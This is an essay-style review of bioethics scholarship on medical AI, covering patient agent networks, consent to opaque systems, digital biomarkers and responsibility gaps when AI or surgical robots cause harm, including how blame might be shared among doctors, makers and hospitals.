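Ranisch and Salloch also see how a personal agent could strengthen patients. It is available at any hour and could help the woman with pelvic pain arrive at the clinic knowing what to ask. Lantos, however, had the medical training to judge the answers. Most patients lack that training, and some may simply come to depend on a machine instead of a doctor.

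### Which changes should medicine accept?

Ranisch and Salloch use the purpose of medicine to decide which changes to welcome, drawing on Edmund Pellegrino's account of medicine as a healing relationship that promotes, restores and preserves health. If trust, confidentiality and shared decisions matter because they serve health, some of them can change as long as patients do at least as well. The agent network would then be acceptable if it helped the woman as much as traditional care does, and even patient autonomy might be reinterpreted.

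They also distinguish changes that are inherent in a technology's features and function from contingent ones, which depend on how people use and interpret it. Attitudes to error are contingent, because accurate AI might make patients less forgiving of doctors' mistakes, but experience of the AI's own mistakes might make them more forgiving. Opaque AI, they suggest, may be inherently incompatible with meaningful informed consent. Good design can influence contingent changes, but inherent ones need stricter scrutiny and may be a reason not to introduce the technology at all. This partly fills the gap in Ranisch's 2021 proposal to ask "how" instead of "whether", because it identifies when "whether" still needs to be asked.

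The appeal to health is weaker. If a clerk read the woman's file out of curiosity and told nobody, the clerk would have wronged her even if she never found out and her health was unaffected. Autonomy also matters apart from health. Doctors respect a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even when the patient will probably die without it.

Ranisch and Salloch qualify their argument with an "if" and mention well-being alongside health. But the clerk did not reduce the woman's well-being either. The Council of Europe's *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship* offers a better test, which judges any new party in care by its effect on the healing relationship as well as on the ends of medicine. It also reports the view that this model of medicine is outdated because patients now manage their own illnesses. But people who manage their own illnesses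 still need confidentiality.

Opacity is also a weaker example than it seems, because patients can give informed consent to a treatment that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it works. To consent to it, patients need to know what the drug is for, how often it helps, what harm it can do and what the alternatives are. An AI system that nobody can explain could meet the same standard if good trials showed how often it was wrong.

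The comparison with lithium has limits, because a developer can update an agent network overnight and make the trial results obsolete, while lithium stays the same. A recommendation also depends on values. If the agents recommend surgery because it ends pain fastest, but the woman cares most about being able to have children, she needs to know which priorities the recommendation reflects. Ranisch and Salloch warn of "computer paternalism" in such cases. But a developer could build a network that prompts her to enter her priorities and reports which ones it used, even if its calculations remain opaque. Much of the problem would then be contingent by Ranisch and Salloch's definition, so it may be hard to tell in advance which changes are inherent.

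Ranisch and Salloch argue that consent is meaningful only if developers involve the patient at the right points. In this case, the network should at least ask her before it shares her data with the insurer's agent, orders a CT scan, which involves radiation, or arranges surgery. If it asked about every step, she would soon agree without reading. Developers should not choose these points alone, since *Trust and Inclusion in Digital Health* (2024) found that app makers' interest in health data may shape their consent screens and make it harder for people to understand what they are agreeing to. Ranisch and Salloch want patients and others affected to take part in the design.

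### When everyday data become health data

A network that manages the woman's pain would probably keep collecting data after the pain is gone. Ranisch and Salloch expect agents to encourage continuous monitoring, and they cite *From Everyday to Existential* (Haltaufderheide, Funer et al., 2025), an earlier preprint by the Potsdam group and colleagues in Tübingen that is also conceptual. Haltaufderheide and Florian Funer led the writing, and Ranisch, the last of six authors, helped develop the ideas and revised drafts.

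A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as blood sugar. A multimodal digital biomarker is a health indicator computed from several kinds of digital data, such as speech, movement and typing. Researchers are studying these indicators for conditions including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, mental illness and heart disease.

Suppose researchers discover that people who type more slowly, pause more when they speak and walk less steadily are more likely to develop dementia. The speed at which a man texts his daughter then becomes health data, although he has done nothing differently. Haltaufderheide and colleagues call this the "healthization" of data. Health also comes to mean a pattern in data, which he and his doctor may be unable to perceive. The pattern depends on whose data the researchers used. If they studied few people like him, his normal way of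 walking may look like a defect.

He can no longer protect his privacy by keeping a diagnosis to himself, because he can't withhold a conclusion that he doesn't know anyone has drawn. He also agreed to the typing app before anyone knew what typing could reveal, so his consent did not cover it. Haltaufderheide and colleagues therefore want controls on how others use data as well as on who receives them. Citing a 2019 analysis by Wachter and Mittelstadt, they write that most data protection laws leave the status of inferred data unclear. People often have no right to see, correct or challenge such data, because the data came from an algorithm rather than from them.

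The authors' last concern is what happens once people can learn about such risks. The man might welcome an early warning, which could increase his autonomy by giving him time to plan. But he might also become a "patient-in-waiting" whom others expect to watch his data and keep his risk down. If he then falls ill, people may think he should have acted sooner. The authors call this responsibilisation, the transfer of responsibility for health from institutions to individuals beyond what is reasonable and fair. People without the devices or the skills to use them may look careless or less deserving of help.

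Haltaufderheide and colleagues offer no evidence that digital biomarkers have had this effect so far, but the mechanism is plausible, especially if insurers start to reward good data. In the interview, Ranisch describes Delphi-2M, an AI model that estimated the risks of hundreds of diseases with remarkable accuracy, but he stresses that it is no oracle for an individual's future. That is a reason to resist the effect, because a prediction that works for large groups is a poor basis for blaming one person who ignored it.

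The authors ask researchers to answer three questions before developing such a biomarker: why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inferences matter for good medicine, and whether the biomarker can achieve its purpose. They think good medicine normally prioritizes suffering over signs that nobody feels, and present illness over future risk. Colonoscopy is an exception, since most patients never feel an adenoma and removing it can prevent cancer. The authors accept exceptions but place the burden of proof on whoever proposes them. That burden would be hard to meet for a biomarker of a disease that doctors cannot yet prevent or treat.

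Three questions at the start cannot settle everything, because someone may find a new use for the same data years later. The authors therefore also call for gradual introduction and continuous monitoring, which fits the group's idea of a social experiment. They say less about people who would rather not know their risks. The Potsdam citizens demanded that anyone who refuses care robots receive equally good care, and the same rule would protect these people too.

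## Who is responsible when medical AI causes harm

Constant monitoring could lead people to blame patients for illnesses they could hardly have prevented. But when an AI system makes a harmful mistake, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Ranisch and Piotr Wiliński, a colleague in Potsdam, argue that doctors can respond by taking on responsibility themselves.

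### Where the gap comes from

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle because their makers specify how they will behave. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

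Responsibility is harder to assign when machines learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, and some machines keep changing their own rules while in use. The maker cannot predict what such a machine will do, and the user cannot control it. One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cause patients distress and expense. A human expert could check each result, but the system is meant for places without one.

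Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. Many medical AI systems stay the same between updates, so their makers can at least measure how often each version is wrong. Matthias rejects this reply because a good average does not rule out a particular error. But medicine routinely relies on averages. A surgeon who knows that an operation goes wrong in 2 percent of cases can responsibly perform it without knowing which patients those will be.

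### A missed tumour

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) apply the idea to a hypothetical radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment comes too late and the patient dies.

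How much we can blame the radiologist depends on what he could have noticed. If the signs of cancer were obvious and he accepted the AI's result without looking properly, this is ordinary negligence, because he had the knowledge and control to prevent the harm. If the hospital gave him only half a minute for each image, it shares the blame. If the signs were too faint for any radiologist to see, he is not to blame, because he would have missed the cancer without the AI too.

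The original case is harder because the radiologist did notice something. But he could not know that this was one of the rare cases in which he was right and the AI was wrong. He also had to decide what to do about the diagnosis. Suppose that 3 of every 100 tumours the system classifies as benign with high confidence are malignant. Whether a 3 percent chance of cancer justifies a biopsy depends on the risks of the biopsy and on what the patient wants. So a doctor who is right to trust the AI's diagnosis can still be responsible for how he acts on it.

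### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers think that existing practices already cover such cases. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, sets out their reasoning without taking sides. Doctors' judgement is often opaque too, since unconscious biases can affect it, yet we still hold them responsible. Daniel Tigard and Ezio Di Nucci conclude that a doctor who chooses to rely on AI can be responsible for the result. Courts and professional bodies also know how to ask a doctor for an explanation. The radiologist could say that he used a tool more accurate than himself. A court or professional body that accepts this has excused him, but it still had someone to ask.

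Lang and colleagues object that a doctor can follow the accepted standard of care and still do wrong if the standard itself is inadequate. They also find it strange to blame only the human for a joint decision just because nobody can blame a machine.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because "responsible" can mean either blameworthy or answerable. Giubilini explains the difference using the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's interpretation of a case from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology, because drivers have a duty not to hit people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it owes nothing, in Kiener's view, because there is no duty to guard against hidden vases. Doctors have a duty to protect patients from harm, so, like the lorry driver, they owe the patient's family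 an answer even if no one is to blame.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

In *Meaningful Responsibilisation* (2026), Wiliński and Ranisch reach a similar position by considering the doctor's role. The one-paragraph conference abstract lists the steps of the argument but gives little support for them, and no full paper seems to have followed yet.

They start from the premise that increasingly autonomous AI strains the usual ways of holding doctors to account. This may leave gaps in responsibility, where it would be unjust to hold medical staff responsible. Some people argue that using AI in healthcare is morally permissible only if we can close these gaps. One proposal is the "responsibilisation" of doctors, who would take on responsibility for AI outcomes because of their professional role. The word can also describe unfairly shifting responsibility onto patients, but here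 doctors accept the responsibility voluntarily.

Wiliński and Ranisch then write that this responsibility could come from the moral obligations doctors already have to the people in their care. They say doctors can, and "perhaps should", extend these obligations to harm from AI, even if they are not responsible for it in the traditional sense. The radiologist might tell the family what happened, apologise, and make sure the hospital and the maker learn of the error.

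The authors set two conditions for responsibility. The first is expertise, the knowledge that enables doctors to fulfil their duties. The second is professional role, which covers the legal and moral standards that define and limit a doctor's duties in each specialty, and the sort of person we expect a doctor to be. They fear that without reasonable conditions, medical staff could become scapegoats for AI, or responsibility could fall on people at random.

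The appeal to existing duties is the best part of the argument, since it explains why the radiologist, rather than the hospital's accountant, should speak to the family. But it also makes it unclear how taking responsibility can be "voluntary". If the duty to answer for such harm comes with the job, the radiologist has it whether he accepts it or not, and Wiliński and Ranisch are closer to the no-gap view than their starting point suggests. If he is free to refuse, there may be nobody to answer to the family. Lang and colleagues, who defend a shared form of responsibilisation, hold that refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy, which is hard to accept.

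The conditions also protect doctors only in part. They would protect a newly qualified doctor who cannot yet judge a scan, but an experienced radiologist meets both conditions even when no human could have seen the cancer. To protect him, Wiliński and Ranisch would need to add a condition about control, such as having enough time to study the image and real freedom to overrule the AI. The radiologist's apology might also invite a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that a more accurate system should lead to fewer errors overall, but that does little to help a doctor who is sued.

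### When the AI knows more than the doctor

The expertise condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves. According to *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, clinicians can normally assume responsibility because they can explain why they think their advice will help, and opaque AI makes that explanation difficult. Matthias had already argued that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than its supervisor. Lang and colleagues think that the more an AI outperforms doctors, the stronger the doctors' duty to work with it or defer to it. If expertise means reading scans better than the AI does, doctors fail the condition when the AI outperforms them, which is also when they have the most reason to use it.

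Expertise more plausibly means the knowledge doctors need for their own duties. The radiologist can know how the system performed in trials, for which patients it is less reliable, and what to do if it is wrong, all without being better than the system at reading images. The abstract allows this reading, but it leaves the radiologist responsible for less. He can answer for relying on the system, for the decision about the biopsy and for the care that follows, but he cannot vouch for the diagnosis itself.

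### Surgeons, robots and patients

Surgeons have worked with robots for decades. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025), with Ranisch as last author, reviews the ethical debate about these robots. The team searched eight databases in January 2023, and two authors independently screened the results. They kept 66 of 1,723 records and rated only 21 of those as higher quality. They excluded purely hypothetical machines, such as fully autonomous surgical robots.

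Most of the authors Haltaufderheide and colleagues reviewed agreed that it must always be possible to assign responsibility, and many tied it to meaningful control. Some see the surgical robot as a tool that passes on the surgeon's movements, which leaves the surgeon fully responsible. Others point out that the robot also changes those movements, for example by suppressing tremor, which makes it less clear who did what. Haltaufderheide and colleagues think the tool view may suit robots with little autonomy but becomes inadequate as robots do more. Some authors wanted surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers to share the duty to compensate patients fairly, but the review found no clear account of what a fair share would be.

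According to the review, surgeons typically need 5 to 20 robotic operations to become proficient, and the whole learning curve may take 100 to 250. Yet 42 American training policies required an average of only about three cases for initial approval. A surgeon can therefore have the professional role before meeting the expertise condition, and a hospital that lets such a surgeon operate alone should answer for that decision.

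Patients seem to want a surgeon in charge. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 former surgical patients of one American medical centre about robots that perform some steps by themselves. While 56 percent were highly willing to have such an operation, only 14 percent were highly willing to let the robot control decisions that could cause a disability. All the patients expected the surgeon to be in the room. Participants also feared that surgeons who relied too much on robots would be unable to take over when a robot failed.

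These answers fit the idea that a surgeon's duties continue while a robot is operating. But the researchers did not identify blame as a theme, and a patient can want the surgeon in control without wanting the surgeon blamed for a faulty machine. The interviewers had also described several benefits of the robots beforehand, which may have made people more willing.

### Makers, hospitals and the law

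Another view is that makers and hospitals should answer for AI errors because they have more control over the system than the doctor does. The maker chooses the data and decides, as in the lung cancer example, whether to risk more missed cancers or more false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives point out that software companies create these systems to influence clinical decisions. The hospital decides whether to buy the system and how many scans each radiologist must read in a day.

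Lang and colleagues therefore divide responsibility between makers, who would anticipate errors and prevent their repetition, and hospitals and their staff, who would explain the AI's role to patients and account for any harm. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) also includes data suppliers. Sharing responsibility is fairer than leaving it all to the doctor, and Wiliński and Ranisch could accept it, although their abstract deals only with doctors. It works only if each party has a definite task, since otherwise each can blame the others.

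Moral responsibility and legal liability can also fall on different parties. The radiologist may owe the family an apology while the maker or an insurer pays. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to cover accidents that are nobody's fault. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker must compensate people injured by a defect, including one caused by the maker's own updates, even if the maker was not at fault.

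The rules still require a defect, and an AI that misses 3 cancers in 100, as its maker said it would, may not have one. The rules also do not settle when a doctor is negligent. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, argue that legal responsibilities are easier to set when AI can explain its results. They also expect such AI to reduce the risk of defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

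### When several agents share the work

Blame is harder to assign in a network of AI agents. Suppose a scheduling agent books a quick, low-resolution scan, an image-reading agent finds nothing on it, and a coordinating agent cancels the follow-up appointment. Each agent works as designed, but together they miss a tumour. Ranisch and Salloch warn that such a network is only as reliable as its weakest agent. The agents may also come from different organisations, and their combined behaviour is hard to predict and certify. To get effective care, patients might then have to accept that "no one" is clearly accountable.

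Ranisch and Salloch note that agents can communicate in ordinary language, so people can review records of the exchange afterwards and may find where the error began. But the records will not establish whether anyone should have foreseen the combination. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) adds that developers and hospitals often mean different things by "agentic". A developer may mean a system that plans, and a hospital one that automates a limited task, so each can assume that the other is responsible for what the system decides. The paper proposes, at a minimum, disclosing what a system can actually do. Making whoever assembles the network responsible for the whole, as a general contractor is for subcontractors, would also help.

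In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people rise as users give up more control. Their main concern is safety, but accountability strengthens their case, because if nobody has to answer for a harm, victims have no one to seek redress from and companies have less reason to prevent further harm. Lang and colleagues point to the harm of rejecting medical AI, since patients also die of cancers that doctors miss.

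That reply works for the radiologist's AI, because a doctor still makes the decision. It is much weaker for a network that can cancel a follow-up on its own, since the developer could require a named doctor to approve each cancellation and still keep most of the benefit. But the doctor must have the time and information to refuse. A doctor who has to approve hundreds of such requests a day would be the scapegoat that Wiliński and Ranisch want to avoid creating.
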